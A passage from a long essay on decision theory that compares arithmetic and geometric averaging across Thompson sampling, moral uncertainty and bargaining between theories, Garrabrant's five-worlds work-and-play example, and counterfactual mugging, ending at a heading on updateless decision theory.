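The learning argument depends on keeping the wolf hypothesis separate from the true one. If we merge the two and the predicted loss is large enough, a becomes a bad act under the merged hypothesis. All of that hypothesis's votes then go against a, and the agent again never tries it.

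A commenter on the essay gave an example where separate hypotheses do badly. Each day, an agent can either guess the combination of a suitcase's six-digit lock, for a reward of 10 if right and 1 if wrong, or pass, for a reward of 9. It cares only about that day's reward. If each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis, passing is not the best act under any of them. Thompson sampling therefore guesses every day, for an expected reward barely above 1, until it finds the combination. If we treat the combination as chance within a single hypothesis, the agent passes and gets 9.

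The guessing comes from counting only the best act under each hypothesis, which ignores how good the second best is. The geometric average isn't the cause, because plurality also guesses, as the commenter pointed out. An agent that applied G directly to the rewards would pass even with a million separate hypotheses, since the reward for passing is 9 under all of them. Garrabrant agreed that Thompson sampling combines two changes, voting and the geometric average, and that they needn't happen at the same level. He still held that Thompson sampling has good long-run guarantees.

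### Looking for a natural grouping

In the finest grouping, every hypothesis is deterministic, so a coin that you know lands heads 60 percent of the time becomes two hypotheses, heads and tails. If you have to guess how the coin will land, Thompson sampling guesses heads 60 percent of the time and is right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), while always guessing heads would be right 60 percent of the time. The coarsest grouping has only one hypothesis, so the method reduces to E. A natural grouping would have to be somewhere in between, and we would need a reason to choose it other than that it gives the answer we like.

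Denti and Pomatto's *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022) gives the smooth model a new foundation and studies a special case that suggests a way to separate doubt from chance. In this case, the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. We could then define a hypothesis as whatever unlimited data would settle, and chance as whatever would still be uncertain. If you kept drawing balls from an urn and putting them back, you would eventually learn the proportion of red but still not know the colour of the next ball. Uncertainty about the proportion is therefore doubt, and uncertainty about the next draw is chance, as in the first table.

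This rule uses only arithmetic averaging for a coin with a known 60 percent chance of heads, because you would learn nothing from more tosses. Someone who followed it would stake all $100 on heads and have to reject Garrabrant's treatment of that bet.

It also requires you to say which observations to imagine repeating. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, hides the result from you, and fills the urn with only red balls if it landed heads and no red balls if it landed tails. If you imagine only drawing repeatedly from this urn, the draws would reveal its contents, so the contents count as doubt and the bet on red is worth $10. If you imagine repeating the toss before each draw, half the draws would be red and no data would improve your prediction of the next one. The contents then count as chance, and the bet is worth $50.50.

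Klibanoff and colleagues' reply to Epstein supports the second answer here, because you know the odds of the toss. But that test requires odds that everyone accepts. If an acquaintance you half trust filled the urn, you would have only your own guess about what they did, and the urn would be worth $10 to you even if your guess was also fifty-fifty. The same problem applies to the three hypotheses about acts a and b, because the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 could be either known frequencies or someone's opinion.

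## Dividing a donation between moral theories

The uncertainty about the urn was about facts, but someone can also know exactly what each option would do and be unsure how much it matters. Suppose a donor has $100 to give and is unsure which of two moral theories is true. She has 0.6 credence, or degree of belief, in theory A, on which a dollar for cause A is worth 1 and a dollar for cause B is worth nothing. She has 0.4 credence in theory B, on which a dollar for cause B is worth 10 and a dollar for cause A is worth nothing. The zero values are a simplification to keep the arithmetic easy.

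| Cause A gets | Cause B gets | Value on theory A | Value on theory B | E over theories | G over theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| $60 | $40 | 60 | 400 | 196 | 128.1 |
| $50 | $50 | 50 | 500 | 230 | 125.6 |
| $0 | $100 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |

Under E, a dollar adds 0.6 to the total if it goes to cause A and 4 if it goes to cause B, so cause B gets the whole donation. Under G, each cause's share equals the donor's credence in its theory. The 10 doesn't affect the shares, just as Tom's 1,000 didn't in the cookie example.

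### Expected choiceworthiness

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the arithmetic average. They argue that we should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for it if that theory is true. Their main argument is that expected utility theory is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and that there is no reason to handle uncertainty about morality differently.

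They also reject the simpler rule of following whichever theory you find most credible, which would send all $100 to cause A. In their example, Sophie has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 0.3. The rival is now the theory she finds most credible, so her choice reverses, although both versions recommend what utilitarianism did. The rule also leaves out how much is at stake. Suppose one option is certainly slightly wrong, and each alternative has an even chance of being gravely wrong. The first, cautious option looks best, even though no theory you believe in recommends it. These examples don't favour E over G, because dividing a theory into identical copies changes neither average, and both averages can select the cautious option.

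Expected choiceworthiness requires a unit that the theories share, since otherwise the donor can't say that a dollar is worth ten times as much on theory B as on theory A. If that ratio is above 1.5, cause B gets everything, and if it is below 1.5, cause A does. When theories have no natural common unit, MacAskill and colleagues think they can still be put on one scale in a principled way. Such methods usually give each theory's values the same spread over the options. If the values on each theory run from 0 to 1, giving all $100 to either cause scores 1 on its own theory. The donor then gives everything to cause A, because their credence is 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B.

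She splits the money under E only if returns diminish. If the value of a gift on each theory were proportional to the square root of the amount given, and the factor of 10 still applied, cause A would get $2.20.

### Fanaticism

If nothing limits the stakes, a theory that the donor hardly believes can determine her whole donation. If she has 0.001 credence in theory B, and B assigns a value of 10,000 to each dollar given to cause B, she would still give cause B all $100. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a woman, Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. But because there are about 10¹⁹ of them, she spends nearly all her time and money on relieving insect suffering that she thinks probably doesn't exist.

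In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Doug is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism and 1 percent sure that lying is absolutely wrong. He can save ten lives by telling a lie. If lying is infinitely bad on the absolutist theory, not lying has the higher expected choiceworthiness, however small his credence in that theory. But he should also have a little credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely bad. The expected choiceworthiness of each option is then undefined, so he may be unable to use it to choose.

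They reply that the same problem arises with facts, such as whether an infinitely good heaven exists. Whatever solves it there should also solve it for moral theories, though they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution. They add that the comparison between the theories could be wrong. If the theories agree on how bad a lie is but not on how good it is to save a life, then saving a life is almost worthless on the absolutist theory, and Doug should lie. This helps in Doug's case, but the answer depends heavily on which value the theories share.

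### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore what happens if theories bargain instead. Imagine that each theory has a representative who wants whatever is best on that theory, and that the donor does what the representatives would agree to. With the credences above, this means choosing the option that maximizes

(u_A − d_A)^0.6 × (u_B − d_B)^0.4

where u_A and u_B are the option's expected values on the two theories, and d_A and d_B are the values of the disagreement point. The donor averages arithmetically over facts within each theory and then geometrically over theories, as in Garrabrant's definition.

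As behind Garrabrant's veil of ignorance, no real negotiation can fail, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points:

- The anti-utopia point gives each theory the value of the worst available option on that theory.
- The random dictator point is a lottery that puts each theory in charge with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it.
- An external point doesn't depend on the values of the options. It might be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best for non-moral reasons.

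If the external point is to do nothing, our donor splits the money $60 to $40 in every case. But the disagreement point can matter a great deal. Abdullah, another of their characters, awards grants and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all species or only of humans. Suppose he has equal credence in the two views and values four applications as follows.

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
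|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the migraine application, the anti-utopia point is 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease wins with (15 − 10) × 9 = 45, and the other two options score zero. With the migraine application, the anti-utopia point is −50 and 0, and cash wins with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. Adding an application that Abdullah would never fund has changed which one he funds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by first removing any option that is worse than another on one theory and no better on the other. Rescaling theories by their spread has the same problem, and the same remedy works.

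Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that bargaining also penalizes risk-averse theories. If, on theory A, the value of a gift to cause A is the square root of the amount, cause A gets only about $50 with the random dictator point and about $43 with the anti-utopia point. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect how much its cause receives.

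Bargaining limits fanaticism. The donor with 0.001 credence in theory B would give cause B ten cents, whatever the stakes. But the protection is incomplete, because a theory's representative has a weak position if disagreement would be terrible according to that theory. If disagreement would be as bad for cause A as losing $50, our original donor would give it only $40. A donor with 0.99 credence in theory A would give cause A nothing if disagreement were as bad for it as losing $9,900, which is 99 times her budget.

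Ignoring the stakes isn't always good, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who only slightly prefers the taste of meat, and who has 0.6 credence that eating it is fine and 0.4 credence that it is on a par with cannibalism. Under E she doesn't eat the meat, which seems sensible. If the representatives bargain over this one meal using the anti-utopia point, they agree on a lottery in which she eats it with probability 0.6.

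Another problem is that the bargain leaves the donor indifferent between a split and a lottery with the same expected values. Suppose she uses a random number to give all $100 to cause A with probability 0.6 and to cause B otherwise. The expected values are 60 and 400, the same as for giving $60 to A and $40 to B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery, though Lloyd isn't sure that he shares this intuition. If Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are right, the bargain doesn't capture why people want to split. The donor could instead average over theories before averaging over the lottery's outcomes. The lottery would then score 0, since one cause always gets nothing, and the split would score 128.1. But, like Alice and Bob, she might then refuse gambles that are better in expectation under both theories.

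### Parliaments and property rights

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related idea, the parliamentary model, in 2009. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion that tried to make the idea precise, calls the model under-specified.

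One difficulty is what the delegates should believe about the vote. Our donor's parliament has 60 delegates for theory A and 40 for theory B. If the delegates expect the majority to win, the 60 have no reason to bargain. If they expect each option to win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, the 60 do have a reason, but the belief is false if the majority actually decides. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a version that uses proportional chances voting, which makes the belief true. If the delegates don't reach a deal, cause A gets the whole donation with probability 0.6 and cause B gets it with probability 0.4, which is the random dictator lottery.

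In Lloyd's proposal, each theory's representative owns a share of your resources, equal to your credence in the theory, instead of having votes. The representative can spend this share, trade it or make contracts about it. Our donor therefore splits the donation into $60 and $40, and a theory's attitude to risk doesn't affect these shares. If the options can't be divided, each representative instead owns a chance of getting to choose, which it can also trade.

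When more than one deal is possible, Lloyd avoids the Nash product because it requires theories to follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and some moral theories are more cautious about risk than the axioms allow. He considers only deals that leave nobody worse off than having no deal, and that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. Each representative ranks these deals, and the solution is the deal whose lowest position in any ranking is highest.

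Contracts matter because dividing the money can waste it. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the example of Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Creating happy people is good on the first view and bad on the second, so if she divides her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. But bed nets that protect children from malaria have some value on both views, so representatives who can make a contract will spend all the money on nets.

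Some large donors already divide their money in roughly this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* argues that expected choiceworthiness seems to lead to a fanatical focus on the long-term future. On its account, bargaining would instead justify something like "worldview diversification", which means dividing a budget among different moral outlooks.

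### Two budgets

Now suppose the donor has equal credence in the two theories and will have $100 in spring and another $100 in autumn. The stakes are high in spring under theory A and in autumn under theory B.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a dollar for cause A on theory A | 10 | 1 |
| Value of a dollar for cause B on theory B | 1 | 10 |

If the representatives bargain over each budget separately, each cause gets $50 from each budget, which is worth 50 × 10 + 50 × 1 = 550 in total on each theory. If they bargain over both budgets at once, cause A gets all the spring money and cause B gets all the autumn money, which is worth 1,000 on each theory.

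Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters more. If she bargains over each decision separately, which they call the small-world version of the problem, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, the grand-world version, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk.

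If the theories share a scale, expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether the donor considers the two budgets together or separately. Each budget adds its own terms to the sum, so she gives the spring money to cause A and the autumn money to cause B in both cases. But if she has no shared scale and rescales each theory's values to run from 0 to 1 for each budget, she is indifferent both times. So the problem arises whenever an agent without a common scale makes each decision in isolation, not only when she multiplies.

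The larger bargain is better on both theories, but it is hard to say exactly what it should cover. The autumn money may never come, for example. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that it would all go to cause B. If cause A gets x dollars in spring, the product of the expected values is

10x × (100 − x + 1,000q)

This is largest when x = 50 + 500q, up to $100. With no chance of an autumn budget, cause A gets $50. With a 5 percent chance it gets $75, and with a 10 percent chance it gets all $100. In that last case theory B's representative expects as much as from separate bargains, but there is a 90 percent chance that cause B gets nothing. A small change in the estimated chance of an autumn budget can therefore redirect half of a real donation.

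For the deal to work, the donor also has to keep to it if the autumn money arrives, just as Alice and Bob have to keep to their plan to live in Atlanta. By then cause A has had its $100, and a new bargain over the autumn budget alone would split that budget evenly. The total value would be 1,050 on theory A and 500 on theory B. A representative of theory B who foresaw this would not have agreed to give up the spring money.

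Lloyd builds contracts about the future into his theory, but he doesn't hold the agent to them. In one of his examples, someone has 100 units of a resource to spend now and a 20 percent chance of getting 100 more later. The later choice has high stakes for both moral theories, but one has more to lose. That theory's representative gives up her share of the present units in return for control of about 75 of the later ones, if they come. But if they do come, Lloyd thinks the agent should give that theory only about 55, because the representatives would have agreed to that if they had known the units were coming. He applies the same rule to changes in credence, so the agent acts as if she had always had her present evidence and credences. This frees her from what he calls the "dead hand" of her past beliefs. The drawback is that the theory that gave up its present units gets less than the contract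 promised. The representatives don't allow for this when they bargain, because Lloyd has them assume that their future contracts will be enforced.

We could try to avoid such problems by bargaining over every choice the donor will ever face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is completely impractical, and that any smaller set of choices is arbitrary. Partly for this reason and partly because of the lotteries, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. They think the best reason to resist this conclusion is the worry about fanaticism.

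### Doubts about morality and doubts about facts

MacAskill and colleagues support their analogy with a case in which the agent can't tell which kind of doubt she has. Sophie thinks it is wrong to eat persons, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. They find it bizarre that she might need to know which it is before deciding what to eat.

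The kind of uncertainty our donor has could greatly change how she divides her $100. Suppose a dollar for cause A, which helps people, is worth 1 whatever the truth about shrimp. A dollar for cause B, which helps shrimp, is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. If she is unsure whether shrimp can suffer, she has one moral theory and averages arithmetically, so the shrimp get all $100. If she is unsure whether their suffering matters, she has two theories and averages geometrically. With doing nothing as the disagreement point, she maximizes a^0.6 × (a + 10b)^0.4, where a and b are the amounts for people and shrimp, and the shrimp get $33.33. She could mistake one kind of uncertainty for the other. Heiyau uses insects as an example of fanaticism under moral uncertainty, but the doubt in that example is about whether insects are sentient.

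MacAskill and colleagues use the thousandth digit of pi to answer the objection that moral truths are necessary, whereas the weather could have been different. The digit couldn't have been different either, but if you haven't worked it out, it seems reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is 7.

Lloyd gives three reasons to reject the analogy. The first is that values on different moral theories have no common unit. Suppose the world's population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion if average happiness fell by half. This is good if total happiness is what matters and bad if average happiness is. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the change matters 12 billion times more on the total view, which is implausible. A different exchange rate gives equally strange results in other cases. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some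 comparisons seem obvious, such as that saving a human life is worth the same on two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count. Lloyd disagrees, because human welfare is the only thing that matters on one version and one of several things that matter on the other. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that we should use G, because rescaling the theories and using E would also avoid the need for a natural common unit. Our original donor would then give everything to cause A.

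Lloyd's second reason for rejecting the analogy between moral uncertainty and uncertainty about facts is that it leads to a regress. Moral theories disagree about how cautious to be with risks to people, so someone may be morally unsure how to handle uncertainty about facts. If moral uncertainty works in the same way, she is also unsure how to handle moral uncertainty, and then how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Lloyd thinks that rejecting the analogy allows her to be certain of a rule such as his. But she would still need a reason to be certain of that rule when she isn't certain how cautious to be.

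His third reason is that empirical risks often average out. Someone who bets on a die thousands of times will almost certainly do best by maximizing expected value each time. Moral theories don't average out, because a theory that is true in one choice is true in every similar choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues also see important differences between empirical and moral uncertainty, but they claim only that these call the analogy into question.

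However, the argument about averaging out applies to some factual doubts as well as moral ones. If shrimp can't suffer, they can't suffer in any of the donor's choices, so doubt about this doesn't average out either. The argument separates risks that vary from one choice to the next, like which ball is drawn from an urn, from doubts that affect every choice in the same way, like what the urn contains. If the donor averaged geometrically over all doubts that affect every choice, she would give the shrimp $33.33 whichever question she was unsure about, and Sophie wouldn't need to know whether her doubt was moral or factual. But the donor would also have to bargain over many ordinary facts, such as whether a charity's programme works at all.

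## Work and play across five possible worlds

The donor's theories bargained over two budgets that could both arrive, but the parts of an agent can also bargain across possible worlds, even though the agent will be in only one of them. In an example that Garrabrant published on 26 November 2022, two thirds of you wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. You could spend all your time on saving the world, because the part that wants this is larger. If the two parts bargain over your time instead, you spend two thirds of it on saving the world and one third on games.

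Then the part that wants to save the world points out that you have much more power to save some worlds than others, so you could look around, work if you seem to have a lot of influence, and play if you don't. If you work in the most promising 60 percent of worlds and play in the rest, you get more time for games and do your work where it helps most.

Garrabrant models this with five worlds, which we can take to be equally likely. You find out which one you are in before you act. Time spent on saving counts i times as much in world i as in world 1. If pᵢ is the share of your time that you spend on saving in world i, the total amount of saving is

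S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

We'll call the part that wants to save the world the saver, and the part that wants games the player.

### One player for all five worlds

Suppose the player is a single unit that wants as much total time for games as possible across the worlds. This total is P = 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅), and the best plan maximizes S^(2/3) × P^(1/3). Garrabrant makes the saver's utility an astronomically large multiple of S, but the multiple drops out of the maximization, as Tom's 1,000 did.

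The best plan is to spend no time saving in worlds 1 and 2 and all your time saving in worlds 3 to 5, which gives S = 12 and P = 2. We can check this with the logarithm of the score, which has one term for S and one for P. Slightly more saving in world i raises the S term at the rate (2/3) × i/12 = i/18 and lowers the P term at the rate (1/3) × 1/2 = 1/6. The gain is smaller than the loss in worlds 1 and 2, equal to it in world 3, and larger in worlds 4 and 5, so no change helps. Spending two thirds of your time saving in every world would give S = 10 and P = 1.67, which are both lower.

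Garrabrant thinks the calculation is wrong about the player. He grants that the saver may care as much about other worlds as about this one, but his own wish is to play games in this world. This is a local preference, meaning it concerns only what happens in its own possible world. If you are in world 5, you never play, and the games you would have played in world 1 do nothing for you. He says the plan exploits the players of worlds 3 to 5, who give up everything for players they don't care about.

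*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests that exploitation among the parts of one mind might be acceptable, because if one part survives they all do, which limits how badly any of them can fare. This may excuse a part that wants to save for crowding out a part that wants to play. But players in different worlds don't survive or die together, so they lack this protection.

### A player in each world

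Garrabrant therefore splits the player into five units, one for each world. Each has a weight of 1/15, and its utility is the share of time that you spend on games in its world, 1 − pᵢ. The saver remains a single unit with a weight of 10/15. The score is now the fifteenth root of

S¹⁰ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

He finds the best plan without calculus, from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means:

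1. Multiply the five players' factors by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. This scales every plan's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which plan is best.
2. The score is now the geometric mean of fifteen numbers. Ten of them are S, and the other five are 10(1 − p₁), 20(1 − p₂) and so on up to 50(1 − p₅).
3. The ten copies of S add up to 10S. The other five add up to 150 − 10S, because 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150 and the subtracted terms come to 10 times S. The total is 150 whatever the plan, so the arithmetic mean is always 10.
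4. The geometric mean can't exceed 10, and it equals 10 only if all fifteen numbers do.
5. This requires 10i(1 − pᵢ) = 10 in every world, so pᵢ = (i − 1)/i. With these shares, S = 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, as it should.

We can also split the saver by world, so that each saver cares only about its own world. The score then has a separate factor for each world, pᵢ² × (1 − pᵢ), which is largest at pᵢ = 2/3. World 5's greater importance only multiplies its factor by a constant, so World 5 no longer gets any extra work, and no trade between worlds can improve the score.

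| Share of time spent on saving | One player, one saver | Five players, one saver | Five players, five savers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| World 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| World 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| World 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| World 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Total saving, S | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Total time for games, P | 2 | 2.28 | 1.67 |

The split changes the plan only because the savers in the last column want different things. If all five wanted to maximize S, each would contribute the same factor, and the result would match the middle column.

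In the middle column, two parts of you average over the same uncertainty differently. The saver averages its utility arithmetically over the worlds you might be in, while the players average theirs geometrically.

### Trading between worlds

The middle column divides the days as a market would, valuing a full day in world i at i, the amount of saving it could produce. All five days together are worth 15. The saver has two thirds of the weight, so it gets time worth 10, and each player gets time worth 1 in its own world. The player of world 1 therefore gets the whole day, and the player of world 5 gets a fifth of it.

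You do no saving at all in world 1, but Garrabrant points out that this doesn't exploit the saver there, because it is happy for you to prioritize other worlds. He thinks the nearest thing to exploitation is in world 5, where you spend 80 percent of your time on saving instead of two thirds. You spend the extra time because the savers in other worlds have preferences about what you do in world 5.

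The players of worlds 4 and 5 can still object that they would get a third of the day each if each world bargained separately, as in the last column. With trade they get a quarter and a fifth, and local players get nothing in return. The saver doesn't gain from trade either, since S is 10 in both cases. Trade only moves playing time from the worlds where it lowers S most to the worlds where it lowers S least.

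Whether the players consent therefore depends on the disagreement point. Garrabrant's calculation sets each player's zero at no games. If each world bargained separately when negotiations failed, no player would accept less than a third of the day for games. S could then never exceed 10, and the saver wouldn't accept less than 10, so the only possible agreement would be to spend two thirds of the day saving in every world.

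A player who doesn't yet know which world it is in still has a reason to accept the trade, because the trade raises its average share of the day for games from 33 to 46 percent. Even the geometric mean of the five players' shares rises, from 33 to 38 percent. Like Bob with the job offer, a player who ends up in world 5 had a good chance beforehand and was unlucky.

Garrabrant describes his solution as "sort of the most updateless version", because it allows as much trade between worlds as possible. He can imagine an argument for playing more, since the parts of you in other worlds that care about this one aren't here to enforce their preferences, but he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less. This fits worlds 4 and 5, where an agent that forgot about the other worlds would play for a third of the day. But in worlds 1 and 2, the same agent would play less than Garrabrant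 recommends, because its saver would no longer be counting on work done elsewhere.

An updateless agent also has to keep estimating the importance of worlds it knows it isn't in. Suppose that time in world 5 counted 50 times as much as in world 1, not 5 times. You would then do best to spend 10/11 of your time in world 5 on saving, and none of your time in the other worlds. In world 4 you would go from working three quarters of the day to not working, although nothing about world 4 had changed.

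### What makes a preference local

Garrabrant's evidence that the player is local is an imagined choice, made before he knew which world he was in. The part of him that wants games can have more playing time concentrated in a few futures or less playing time spread equally, and it chooses the equal spread. He concludes that this earlier player is a coalition of many versions of him, who won't trade away unlimited amounts of one another's games.

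But diminishing returns could also explain the choice, since the first hour of games may be more fun than the fifth. Suppose a single player adds up its utility over all five worlds, and its utility in each world is the square root of the time it gets there. The best shares of time to spend saving are then 0, 0.64, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.94, so you play at least a little in every world without splitting the player. Splitting a player who already has diminishing returns would count its caution twice, as the Kelly bettor does by taking the logarithm twice.

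The player might also care about all its versions and want them treated fairly. It would then multiply their playing times and, before learning which world it was in, make the same choices as five local players. It would differ from them only after learning its world. In world 5, it would keep to the plan, whereas a local player would want to renegotiate.

*Where do selfish values come from?* examines how an agent could come to have preferences like the local player's. One agent it describes starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Once this agent knows it is in world 5, it cares only about games in world 5. In the comments, the author illustrates the drawback with an example. You are about to be copied, and one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand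 you would want it to choose the two units, but if it cares only about its own pleasure, it will take the one.

Multiplying gives a different answer to this example. Each option leaves one copy with no pleasure, so if we treat each copy as a unit and set its zero at no pleasure, both options score zero. Before copying, you would want the chooser to toss a coin, which gives the chooser an expected 0.5 and the other copy an expected 1.

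The essay discusses what someone should do once their values have narrowed. An AI with this design would freeze its current values, since that is the best way to satisfy them. A human might decide that observations should never have changed their values, and rewind to what they cared about before. If the player froze its values on arriving in world 5, it would ask for a third of the day, as in the last column of the table. If it rewound them and cared about the total, it would accept the first column and work all day. The essay doesn't choose between the two.

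Garrabrant's examples are inconsistent about which uncertainties to average geometrically and which arithmetically. A day after this one, he published the story of Alice and Bob, in which he treats Bob as a single unit across worlds. But Bob's wish to live in a city he likes seems at least as local as a wish to play video games. Garrabrant could reply that a couple's sense of fairness covers their whole plan, but the same could be true of a person's parts.

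### Whether an agent could be wrong about it

Garrabrant says that the player isn't making a mistake by ignoring other worlds. On Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, however, the other worlds are real. Every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, and you have a successor in each. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves argues that you should care about all your future branches, and that the probabilities in decision theory measure how much you care about each one. If the player's utility is its playing time, it should then care about the total, as in the first column.

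*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) objects that your successors are a group of people, and that a weighted sum lets small gains for some outweigh a large loss for one. In its main example, a shark has bitten off your leg and a clinic offers to replace it. You might accept a small risk of losing the other leg. You would probably feel differently if you learned that the clinic copies your whole body and takes the new leg from the copy, who wakes up legless in another ward. It doesn't seem to help if that ward is in another branch with a very low probability.

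This supports Garrabrant's worry about exploitation, but not the geometric average in particular. The paper suggests not knowingly letting any successor fall below a set minimum. It also suggests that unequal good luck is less objectionable than unequal bad luck, so you might have most of your successors buy losing lottery tickets to make sure that one wins, whereas a Kelly bettor would refuse most lotteries.

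The paper also denies that rationality can tell you which of these preferences to have. Rationality only tells you how to act on them, and decision theory's one restriction is that the things you care about be real. On this view the player can't be irrational for being local, but it could be mistaken about a fact. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* asked whether people are really selfish or only act as if other people's experiences were less real than their own. Evidence for Everett's interpretation should matter to the player if it ignores games in other branches because it doubts that those branches exist, but not if it just doesn't want those games.

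*A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) tries to show that rationality does settle the matter. One of its axioms, diachronic consistency, requires you to like a plan at least as much as another if all your future selves would. Together with the other axioms, this implies that you maximize a sum of utilities weighted by the quantum probabilities. If an agent bargains afresh in each of the five worlds, each future self prefers to spend two thirds of its time on saving, so the axiom requires the agent to prefer that plan beforehand. But if there is one saver and one player, both would be better off under the plan in the first column. An agent that wants to multiply therefore has to give up either the axiom or the better plan.

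Garrabrant considers someone who says they want to maximize the logarithm of the total number of paperclips across all branches. Suppose this is your goal, a thousand branches contain 100 paperclips each, and you can swap the 100 in yours for an even chance of 250 or none. One branch barely affects the total, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over such a small change, so you accept. If you made the same choice in every branch, with independent results, the total would almost certainly be close to 125,000, so you would still accept. Someone who instead multiplied the numbers in the branches would refuse. Garrabrant replies that caring about the total already assumes the arithmetic answer. He thinks people who say they want this are probably wrong about what they want, because sums are easier to think about than products.

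The saver in his example also cares about a total. If it is wrong about that and wants the worlds saved evenly, it should multiply across worlds as the players do, and you should spend two thirds of your time on saving in every world. The case for working harder in the worlds where you have more influence depends on the saver being right to add. Adding is plausible for saving lives, since a life in one world seems to count as much as a life in another. *Geometric UDT* calls this kind of concern a "nosy neighbor" when it appears in a hypothesis about values. Adding is less plausible for a saver who mainly wants this world, the one with their family in it, to survive.

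## Counterfactual mugging

In the five-worlds example, working in one world let you play in another, but each act affected only the world where you took it. With a reliable predictor, what you would do in one world can change what you get in another. Vladimir Nesov gave the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post from March 2009.

Omega is a being that never lies and can always predict what you would do. It tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had never heard of this arrangement, and you will never meet Omega again.

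Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

more than a policy of refusing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. An updateless agent goes by the first calculation and pays, while an updateful agent goes by the second and refuses.

### The case for refusing

The simplest reason to refuse is that the $10,000 is no longer available. Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly every branch of an Everettian universe. Almost none of your successors gets the $10,000, so even someone who cares about all of them has no reason to pay.

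*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post from 2009, asks where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. They aren't your current probabilities, since you know the coin landed tails. Pointing out that people who pay do better on average doesn't settle the question, because that average includes the heads branch, and the dispute is about whether you should still count it.

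An updateful agent that knew about the deal before the toss would try to bind itself to pay, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused. In Nesov's problem it has no chance to do this. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent that follows either of the two most common decision theories refuses when Omega asks, though it would have agreed beforehand. These are causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Such an agent therefore has an incentive to rewrite itself before it meets Omega.

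### The case for paying

A commenter on Nesov's post suggests imagining that the coin lands heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay $100 on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, heads and tails were equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, which requires paying when the coin lands tails.

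Another commenter gives a more ordinary example, in which a company has two $100 raffle tickets left and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably agree that you owe Bob $100, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a friendship with Bob to protect, and you may want him to do the same again. The example also lacks the condition that Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Nesov's problem has no friendship or future favours, only the trade between the two outcomes.

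### Updateless decision theory

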